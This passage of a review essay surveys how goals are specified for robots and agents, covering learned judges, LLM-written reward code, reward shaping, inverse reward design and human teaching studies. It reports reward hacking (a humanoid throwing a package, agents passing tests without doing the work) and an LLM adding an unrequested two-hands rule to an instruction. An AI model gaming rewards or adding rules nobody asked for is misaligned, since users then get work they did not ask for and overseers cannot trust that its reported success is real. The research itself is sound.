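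A further test separated the goal from the means of reaching it. After training, the researchers made all red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then retrained the policy while keeping the judge fixed, which raised success to 69.3 per cent. The judge's standard for success still applied, although some of the methods the policy had learned no longer worked.

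### Judges for real robots

Current judges usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge numbers of images and sentences. It can connect the word "drawer" with pictures of drawers before any training on robot data. But it lacks training in recognising failure, since most robot recordings show people or skilled policies succeeding.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned examples of success into examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction, the reverse of hindsight relabelling. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might propose "place pepper in the shelf", which the robot partly achieved because it moved the pepper, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it did not achieve. The researchers also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks, and added recordings of real attempts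 that people had scored. Altogether they had 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

On 2,831 test examples with human-checked scores, the larger of the two new judges was off by an average of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, by 0.906. Both of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The larger judge's error varied a lot, and on recordings from one two-armed robot it was 1.394 points. Without the artificial failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

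The researchers then used the larger judge to train a real robot arm. Success at pulling out a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person supplied the rewards and 45 per cent when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so training with the judge led to only two more failures than training with the person. The gap was wider on the other task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, where the robot succeeded in 50 per cent of trials with the judge and 75 per cent with the person.

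*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to estimate progress at each moment of a video, using over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. For a successful demonstration, the training label is the fraction of the video that has passed. These labels are easy to produce, but they define progress on an instruction by elapsed time. If a demonstrator spends the first 60 per cent of the video reaching for the handle, the task is labelled 60 per cent done before the drawer has moved.

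Failed attempts have no such labels, so the judge learns from them by comparing two videos for the same instruction and picking the better attempt. It also trains on videos of the wrong task, with a progress label of zero throughout, and on videos that run partly backwards, with labels that fall as the robot appears to undo its work.

To test Robometer, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings and checked whether it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in the right order. Their scale runs from −1, if every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, if every pair is in the right order. Robometer scored 0.64, while the two RoboReward judges scored 0.50 and 0.47. Ties add nothing to the score, which probably puts a judge that gives only five different scores at a disadvantage. Still, Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's own data, and 0.31 when trained without the comparisons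 and failures.

In an experiment on a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent, while the smaller RoboReward judge raised it to 55. The RoboReward judge often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Such errors matter more in training than in a test, because the policy learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards.

### Reward code written by a language model

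A language model can instead write a reward function as ordinary code, which people can read, unlike a judge's standard inside a large network. The best-known early system, Eureka (2023), receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several candidate rewards. It trains a policy with each one and uses a summary of the training statistics to revise the best candidate. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

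Eureka improves only on the best reward from its latest round, so it can lose a good one from an earlier round. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses three kinds of prompt, which ask the language model to try unusual ideas, make cautious repairs, or combine two good rewards. Each round produces 16 candidates. On a scale where a bare success signal scores 0 and the benchmark's hand-written reward scores 1, Eureka averaged 1.46 across six tasks and R²E averaged 2.49. The largest improvement over Eureka was on a cabinet task, where the raw score rose from 0.38 to 1.00, compared with 0.12 for the hand-written reward.

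These comparisons make the language model look somewhat better than it is. The search picks its winner using the same task metric that the researchers then report, and the people who wrote the original rewards had no such search. More importantly for the meaning of the instruction, the benchmark has to supply that metric, which is forward speed for a four-legged robot and success rate for the two-handed tasks. So somebody had already defined success in a formula, and the language model had to find a reward that trained the robot well by that definition.

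If the metric leaves out part of the instruction, the search can leave it out too. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave Eureka a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target. The success rate was fine because the package arrived, and Eureka's training statistics did not show the throw.

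Their own system uses a vision-language model to analyze videos of each trained policy. The model divides the instruction into steps, scores each step, describes what went wrong and rewrites the code. On four humanoid tasks, the system scored 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for hand-written rewards. GPT-4.1 gave these scores, so they measure agreement with another model's interpretation of the instruction, not a person's.

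The package task also shows a language model adding to its instructions. In one run, the printed instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it. The model's list of steps required both hands on the box. When the robot leaned on the box with its torso instead, the model treated this as a fault and changed the code to withhold the reward for forward movement unless both hands were touching it. Most people would probably prefer the two-handed version, but the instruction didn't specify hands, and leaning on the box also maintains contact.

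Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, use GPT-6 Astra to write both a reward and an example motion. After training, the model reviews the robot's behavior and revises either or both. In a user study covering 19 tasks on four robots, ratings averaged 3.97 for this method, 3.60 when the first motion stayed fixed, and 2.10 for a method like Eureka that revised only the reward. For a handstand by a gorilla-shaped robot, the successful motion folded the legs inward before the robot went upside down. The word "handstand" does not specify where the legs go, so the system's choice of motion depended partly on how easily the robot could learn it.

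A language model can also translate a sentence into a formal goal. ViLaIn, which Guo and colleagues describe, converts an instruction and an image of the scene into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal in a standard planning language. A conventional planner then searches for actions that reach the goal. As with reward code, a person can inspect the result before the robot moves.

### Language models that act on the instruction

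The last route has no separate reward or formal goal. The language model chooses actions based on the instruction, and its earlier training determines how it interprets the words. With robots, other software usually handles the movements. SayCan, for example, chooses from a fixed set of learned skills by combining each skill's relevance to the instruction with an estimate of how likely the skill is to work from the current state. Code as Policies has the model write a short program that calls functions for vision and movement.

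This makes new instructions easy to try, since nobody has to train a policy or a judge for each one. It also means that no score defines success while the agent works. If the agent interprets "tidy the counter" as permission to throw away a shopping list, somebody has to notice the mistake, because there is no formula to check the result against.

A prompt for such an agent is usually underspecified, so several different results would satisfy it. The agent can guess which one the user wants, or ask. KnowNo, another system in Guo and colleagues' review, estimates whether the instruction and the scene support a sufficiently certain choice, and asks for clarification if they don't. For example, an agent told to "put the bowl away" would have good reason to ask if there were two bowls on the counter. This works only if the agent's uncertainty is accurate, because an agent that is too confident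 that the user means the nearer bowl won't ask.

### What the words leave open

Suppose that every word leads the robot to the right object and the right kind of movement. Several things are still undecided.

An instruction can leave open which object or request the user has in mind, since people rely heavily on context. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that turns people's comments on a robot's last attempt into new reward code. One person wrote, "no, get it to the center." Here "it" was a ball and "the center" was the middle of a target. The robot had already been trying to put the ball there, so the person was rejecting the attempt but keeping the goal. The person had also asked earlier for the robot to start further back, and presumably still wanted that. The system gives a language model the history of requests and images of the attempt, and the model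 rewrites the comment as a complete goal before any coding begins.

The instruction also rarely specifies how far, how fast or how carefully to act. When someone told ROSETTA's robot that it was going "way too fast", the new code deducted half a point whenever the speed exceeded 0.02. The user gave no number, and a limit of 0.01 or 0.05 would also have fitted the comment. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey judges that measure progress. They find that most of these judges are given their goals in words, and warn that words can leave out physical details, especially in longer tasks.

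An instruction also leaves open what happens to anything the user doesn't mention. In AGILE's world, an instruction to build an L-shape from red blocks is satisfied wherever the blue blocks end up. That is fine for blue blocks or a cup on the counter, but it can be a problem if the unmentioned object is a full glass of wine. The instruction doesn't distinguish between the cup and the wine, so the system has to get the difference from the training examples, the language model's general knowledge or another sentence.

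Instructions also leave open what the agent may do on the way to the goal. AGILE's judge receives only single states, so it has no record of how the agent reached them. RoboReward's judges receive the whole video, but their scoring guide bases the score on whether the final state satisfies the requirements. A robot that slammed the drawer open and then pushed it back to the right position could still earn a 5.

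This gap matters more for language-model agents because they have more ways to reach a result. Suppose an agent has to find a document online and a website refuses it access. The user probably didn't say whether the agent should look for a way around the refusal or stop and report it, though a person doing the same job would often know which to do.

### The case for language

The best argument for instructions is that people already give each other instructions that leave out most of what they want, because listeners can supply the rest. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can supply much of it too. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow language, gives the example "stack the two lightest boxes". A robot can follow this without a new reward or a photograph if it can work out which boxes are likely to be light. General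 knowledge also bears on the full glass of wine. Success examples would have to show the glass upright repeatedly, but a language model may be able to infer that it should stay upright from the many accounts of spilled drinks in its training data.

Words can also express conditions that a picture can't. A user can add the exception "without moving the cup" in four words instead of taking a new set of photographs. One of ROSETTA's users asked the robot to push an object between two bins, "or pick it up if that's too hard". A photograph of the finished scene couldn't show that second option, because it concerns the method and depends on how the first attempt goes. But users have to think of an exception before they can name it, so language helps less with the requirements that worried Yudkowsky and Soares, which are too obvious for anybody to mention. For those requirements, the argument for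 using instructions rests only on background knowledge.

A user can correct an instruction while the robot is working. Yao and colleagues describe an assistive feeding robot whose user explains, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly." A trach, or tracheostomy, is an opening in the windpipe, so the remark gives the robot a new limit and the reason for it. Hi Robot, in Guo and colleagues' review, converts interruptions like this into updated commands for the policy that moves the arm. Evidence that corrections work is weaker than evidence that instructions work. Of the 105 papers, Guo and colleagues found only 30 in which an observed outcome led to a revision that changed what the agent did next.

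ROSETTA offers some of that evidence, although each comment starts a new round of training and so takes effect only on the next attempt. Across 116 comments, the trained robots succeeded 87 per cent of the time and people were satisfied with 86 per cent of the results. Srivastava and colleagues had good reason to measure satisfaction separately. When they removed the step that interprets the comment, the language model often made only small changes to the old reward, so the robot kept succeeding at the old task and its success rate looked better than the full system's.

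## What can a reward function express, and why is it hard to write?

A designer who doesn't want a model to interpret "open the middle drawer" can write the reward function by hand. A reward function ranks every possible course of action, including those that fail. Success examples don't rank one way of succeeding above another, and an instruction such as "be careful with the glass" doesn't specify how much extra time the robot should take to be careful.

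Suppose the robot earns 10 points for opening the drawer, loses 0.1 points for every second it takes, and loses 20 points if it breaks a glass on the counter. It can open the drawer in 20 seconds with a 5 per cent chance of breaking the glass, or in 40 seconds with no risk. Without discounting, the quick method scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points on average and the careful one scores 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot should use the quick method. If the penalty for breaking the glass were 50 points, the quick method would average only 5.5 and the robot should use the careful one. The two methods tie when the penalty is 40 points.

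Anyone who can read the formula can work this out before the robot moves, and can also see that it has no term for the cup. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends going further and choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If the robot loses 1 point per second until the drawer is open, its total is minus the number of seconds taken. If a game-playing agent gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected total is its probability of winning.

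### When the reward hypothesis holds

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, would make reward functions the most general kind of specification. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

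- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
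- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They are enough to give every complete history a value u. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in u that it causes, but calculating that reward might require a perfect memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes this requirement. With it, the value of a history h with step t added in front is

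u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

so the reward r(t) depends only on the latest step. A reward of this kind is a *Markov reward*. The discount factor may differ from step to step, which makes the result more general than the fixed γ of most reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. Suppose the user wants the drawer open as soon as possible, but with at most a 1 per cent chance of a broken glass. A quick method with a 2 per cent risk exceeds the limit, so the user prefers a slow, safe one. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot does the job at all, the quick method's overall risk falls to 1 per cent, which is within the limit, so the user now prefers it. This reversal violates independence, as does a similar example in the paper. No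 reward function can express such a limit exactly. The designer can penalise broken glass, but then the robot will accept more risk whenever it saves enough time.

Completeness is also disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Someone might feel that a passenger's safety and time have no common scale, but a taxi's reward function has to put them on one. One alternative is to give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies, which a single one can't. Bowling and colleagues reply that several rewards can express more only by giving up at least one of the five conditions.

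### A goal that no Markov reward fits

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from behaviour instead of preferences between histories. In one version of their question, the designer divides all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher total reward than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some divisions, no Markov reward function does this.

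For example, suppose a robot visits a left and a right cabinet in turn, equally often, and leaves each one's drawer either open or closed. The user doesn't mind which, as long as the robot does the same at both. The reward function's only inputs are the cabinet's position and the robot's action there. It gives a reward of *a* for leaving the left drawer open and *b* for leaving it closed, and *c* and *d* for the same actions on the right.

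| Left drawer | Right drawer | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | a + c | Yes |
| Closed | Closed | b + d | Yes |
| Open | Closed | a + d | No |
| Closed | Open | b + c | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger, so no choice of numbers works. For example, giving 1 point for each open drawer gives the four policies 2, 0, 1 and 1, which puts an acceptable policy last.

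Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the robot must choose different actions in the two states. They also give a more everyday example, an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such goals violate the fifth condition, because the value of closing the right drawer depends on what the robot did on the left. If the state also records what the robot did at the previous cabinet, the reward function can express the goal by giving 1 point for a match.

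These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew acceptable sets at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment and the acceptable policies, and nobody has such a description for a kitchen.

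Another of their theorems, which matters more in practice, shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single function that suits them all. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to write the right function, even with a perfectly clear idea of the task.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Abel and Ho define a reward function's meaning as the ordering of behaviour it produces, so the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. Doubling every reward preserves the ordering, but adding a constant to every reward can change it. If a robot loses 1 point per second until the drawer opens and the episode ends, it does best by opening the drawer quickly. If the designer adds 2 points to every second, the robot gains 1 point per second while the drawer stays shut, and its best policy is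 never to open it.

This makes it risky to add hints, a practice called *reward shaping*. Designers add hints because a reward for success alone is hard to learn from. But if they add a point for each centimetre the gripper moves towards the handle, the arm can move back and forth forever, collecting points on every approach.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such bugs. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

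F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the run ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.) The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't affect, so the best policy stays the same. If Φ is minus the distance to the handle and γ is 1, moving 5 centimetres closer earns 5 points and moving back costs 5, so the arm gains nothing by going back and forth.

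Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know what makes it harmless in their particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies, including changes that are not simple additions.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. The hints therefore act as a first guess about how to reach the goal, which experience can correct, but they don't bring the original reward any closer to what the designer wanted.

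### The reward as evidence of what its author wanted

A reward function gives an exact number for every state, including states its designer never considered, but it can be unclear whether the function captures what the designer intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward as too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation of it.

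*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, staying off the grass where possible, and writes a reward to that effect. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through it.

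Their method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for each type of terrain and w a candidate for the weights she really wants. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. φ̃ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows Alice's reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β is a measure of Alice's skill as a reward designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which corrects for candidates that would make any behaviour look good.

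Suppose the true weight for lava could be −10, 0 or +10, all equally plausible beforehand. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 and all three candidates give the same w·φ̃. They remain equally plausible after the robot takes Alice's reward into account, even if she wrote 0 for lava. But her weights for dirt and grass did affect the robot's behaviour in training, so they are evidence about the true weights.

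To handle this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case, choosing the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible weights. If it maximised the average reward instead, the −10 and +10 would cancel out and it would drive through the lava. In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, the cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It also avoided lava when it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Inference also became harder for the cautious robot, which had to find weights on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on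 the sorted squares and work out how uncertain those weights were.

A robot that plans for the worst avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method also needs a description of the training environment and a range of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true one. The experiments used simple weighted sums as reward functions on small grids, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test their assumption about designers on real people.

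A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), uses the same reasoning to make Alice's job easier. She writes a separate reward for each environment, without worrying whether it works in the others, and the program infers the true reward from all the rewards she wrote.

### How people write rewards for driving

Reward functions used for driving contain mistakes much more basic than a missing term for lava. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash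 a higher total reward.

Knox shows how this happens with a simple sum. If the car earns a point for each of four stretches of progress and loses one for crashing, a drive that makes all four and then crashes earns 3 points, while staying parked earns nothing. Each number looks reasonable by itself because progress is good and crashing is bad.

A reward function can also rank three outcomes correctly and still allow far too much risk. Suppose that arriving is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and arrives on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per trip, and driving scores better than staying parked until the car crashes on one trip in six. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections, which Knox quotes, gives 1 point for success and deducts 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, this reward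 favors driving over staying put unless the car crashes more than once in eleven crossings.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping. They rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, or penalised them for changing lanes. This behaviour is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used shaping, and none of the eight used a recognised safe method or kept the shaping rewards separate from the true reward.

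Driving rewards are hard to write partly because a good one has to weigh journey time, collisions, the law, fuel, comfort and the effects on everyone nearby, and people in different regions would weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues also found no established way to measure how well a reward reflects what people want. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concluded that researchers working on driving still pay too little attention to designing rewards.

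### Trial and error

All eight groups of driving researchers who told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and changed the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

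The researchers then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants were mostly PhD students, with some advanced undergraduates, from four US research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

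A reward of 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added hints, and 53 per cent ended up with a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts.

The main cause was a misunderstanding of what the numbers do. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states by how good they seemed, without working out how the points would accumulate. One of them chose these values:

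| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| **Hungry** | 0.3 | −1.0 |

With this seemingly sensible ranking, an agent can collect 0.3 points per step by standing at the water and drinking. Going to the food risks thirst and a loss of 1 point per step, so the agent's best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

The layout also affected whether a reward worked. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, because it suggests that people write rewards that suit some situations and not others.

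Trial and error also led people to choose rewards that suited particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms in favour of one that scored 1,031. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by how well agents learned the real task, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a reward may work well in one experiment largely because of the settings used there.

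The study covers one artificial task, and experienced engineers with more than an hour might do better. But real tasks rarely have only four numbers to choose or such a clear measure of success.

### Tests and answer checkers as rewards

Programming and mathematics tasks can avoid some of this tuning, because a program can often check the result. *Reward Function Design* mentions a reward that gives points when code passes *unit tests*. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. A test for a number-sorting program might supply 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. For mathematics problems, an answer checker compares a language model's final answer with a stored one. Developers can use either result as the reward when they train a language model.

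A test suite works as a reward function because it gives an exact score to any program, including ones its author never imagined, and people can read it line by line. It also resembles a set of examples, since each test is one sample of correct behaviour. A program that sorts will pass three sorting tests, but so will a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one. More tests rule out more wrong programs, just as more photographs of the open drawer rule out more wrong goals. Unlike a set of success examples, a test suite also identifies failures, so nobody has to train a classifier to infer them.

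Some tests state a rule instead of a single answer, for example that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. Such a rule rules out stored lists if the test runs it on enough new inputs. But it still leaves open anything it doesn't check, such as whether the program is fast or deletes a file along the way. An answer checker leaves even more open, because a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns as much as one that reasons correctly. (Agents may also find ways to pass tests without doing the work.)

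*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) applies the idea to simulated robots. It splits the two jobs of a shaped reward between two kinds of test. *Pass-fail tests* define the goal, and *indicative tests*, which return a number such as average speed, only guide learning. Both kinds evaluate a whole attempt instead of a single step, so the designer doesn't have to predict how points will accumulate.

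The learning algorithm still needs a reward, and the program builds one by comparing pairs of attempts:

1. The attempt that passes more of the pass-fail tests is better. If both pass them all, they tie.
2. If they pass the same number, the better attempt is the one that passes the test agents have failed most often so far.
3. If that doesn't separate them, the program compares their indicative scores, beginning with the measure that has improved least.

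A network learns to give higher totals to the better attempts, and a second network divides each total into rewards for individual steps.

One task was to make a two-legged robot run. The benchmark's hand-written reward is

((3 × height + uprightness) / 4) × ((5 × speed + 1) / 6)

where each term is a score for that part of the task. Although height counts three times as much as uprightness, the robot trained on this formula ran upright with its torso too low. The test-driven version required a torso height above 1.2, a nearly vertical torso and a speed of 8, with no weights between them. The resulting robot ran just as fast and met both posture requirements. Across the tasks tested, the method did as well as the hand-written rewards or better, but it learned more slowly at first and its robots moved less steadily. When Yu and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm, it fell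 well short of the hand-written reward on some tasks.

They also prove that training never moves the policy further from the set of policies that pass every test, provided that the learned totals rank attempts by how close they are to passing. The three comparison rules only approximate that ranking. The designer also has to choose thresholds instead of weights, and a threshold can be just as arbitrary. For example, a robot with a torso height of 1.19 fails the test however well it runs.

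## Do examples or instructions convey more, and do they work better together?

Someone who wants a learner to open the middle drawer can show it a photograph of the drawer open, give it a written or spoken instruction, or do both. Which works best depends on how complicated the goal is and whether the person and the learner perceive the same things. The clearest evidence comes from people teaching other people.

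### People teaching people

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, paired strangers online to play a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's shape and colour determined its value. Circles gained points, squares lost them, triangles were worth nothing, and the colour set the amount. Learners saw only the shapes and colours, while teachers saw the points. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the learner's screen. The table gives the average final scores.

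| Teaching method | Teacher also saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours were almost no help. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help with a new arrangement of objects. Demonstrations still worked, because the learner could see that the teacher was collecting circles, even though the teacher couldn't.

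When both players saw the same things, messages and demonstrations led to similar scores, but learners took different information from them. Learners who received messages knew which combination of colour and shape was worth most. Those who watched demonstrations better understood the value of circles in general but missed the differences between them.

A second study, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied the difficulty of the rule. Each object had one of two colours, one of two shapes and one of two fills, and was worth either 1 or −1. In the simplest version, one feature decided the value. For example, all blue objects might be good. In a harder version, a teacher described the good objects as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Afterwards, learners said which of the eight kinds of object were good.

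Across 208 pairs, language did better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rule became more complex. The study's regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on an overly simple rule, such as "all triangles are good".

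In another experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers. All the teachers could still teach the simple rule, but learners picked it up more slowly from the messages of teachers who couldn't see these features than from demonstrations. For the harder rule, only messages from teachers who could see the features worked well. Teachers rated demonstrations easy to give, but learners rated them hard to interpret.

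A person and a robot often perceive a kitchen differently. If the robot's camera can't distinguish brass from steel, the instruction "open the drawer with the brass handle" won't help it, but a photograph of the right drawer open might. The game is only loosely comparable to this case, because learners watched the teacher's whole route rather than only the outcome. Messages also went only one way, so learners couldn't ask what a teacher meant.

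### Language models on ambiguous tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous tasks. In each task, the answer was X or Y depending on one feature of a sentence. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and either could be the feature that determines the answer.

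The first test gave two labelled sentences whose labels fitted both features, along with an instruction that either named the right feature or withheld it. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close, while the other models did much worse. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and most models got about half the answers right, no better than guessing. However, people still scored 100 per cent on the task about whether the sentence contained a negation, apparently because the word "not" was so noticeable that they assumed it was the relevant feature.

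The second test replaced the instruction with up to 20 labelled examples. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of showing which one matters, so five examples are enough about 94 per cent of the time (1 − ½⁴). An ideal learner would make no mistakes once an example had shown this. None of the models or groups of people did that well, though the best model did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted. People therefore did almost perfectly when given one clear sentence, but not when given a series of examples.

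Tamkin and colleagues took a model that had not been trained with human feedback and trained it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. It then caught up with the best model on the other two. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference.

These models are long out of date, but examples can still mislead newer ones. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model had to pick the even number from a list. With examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it was right 94 per cent of the time. When the second example was instead [4, 3] → 4, so the even number came first in every example, accuracy fell to zero. It's debatable whether the model made a mistake, since "pick the first number" fitted these examples equally well.

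A few clear examples can be enough to show a model which task is meant. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on turning verbs into the past tense. Examples with verbs such as "put", which don't change, are ambiguous because they also fit the simpler task of copying the word. Even when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the model was right 95 per cent of the time. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that adding context about a task reduces ambiguity on average, though it may not in every case.

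### How two vague specifications can settle a goal

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting all these kinds of information as choices a person makes from a set of options, which is often implicit. For example, someone who gives an instruction could have said something else, and someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on.

To interpret a choice, the robot needs the set of options, C, and a *grounding*, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. An instruction translates into all the behaviours that fit it, each equally likely. A written reward function translates into the behaviour it produces in training, as in inverse reward design. If r is the reward function the person really has in mind, the probability that they choose option c is

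P(c|r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

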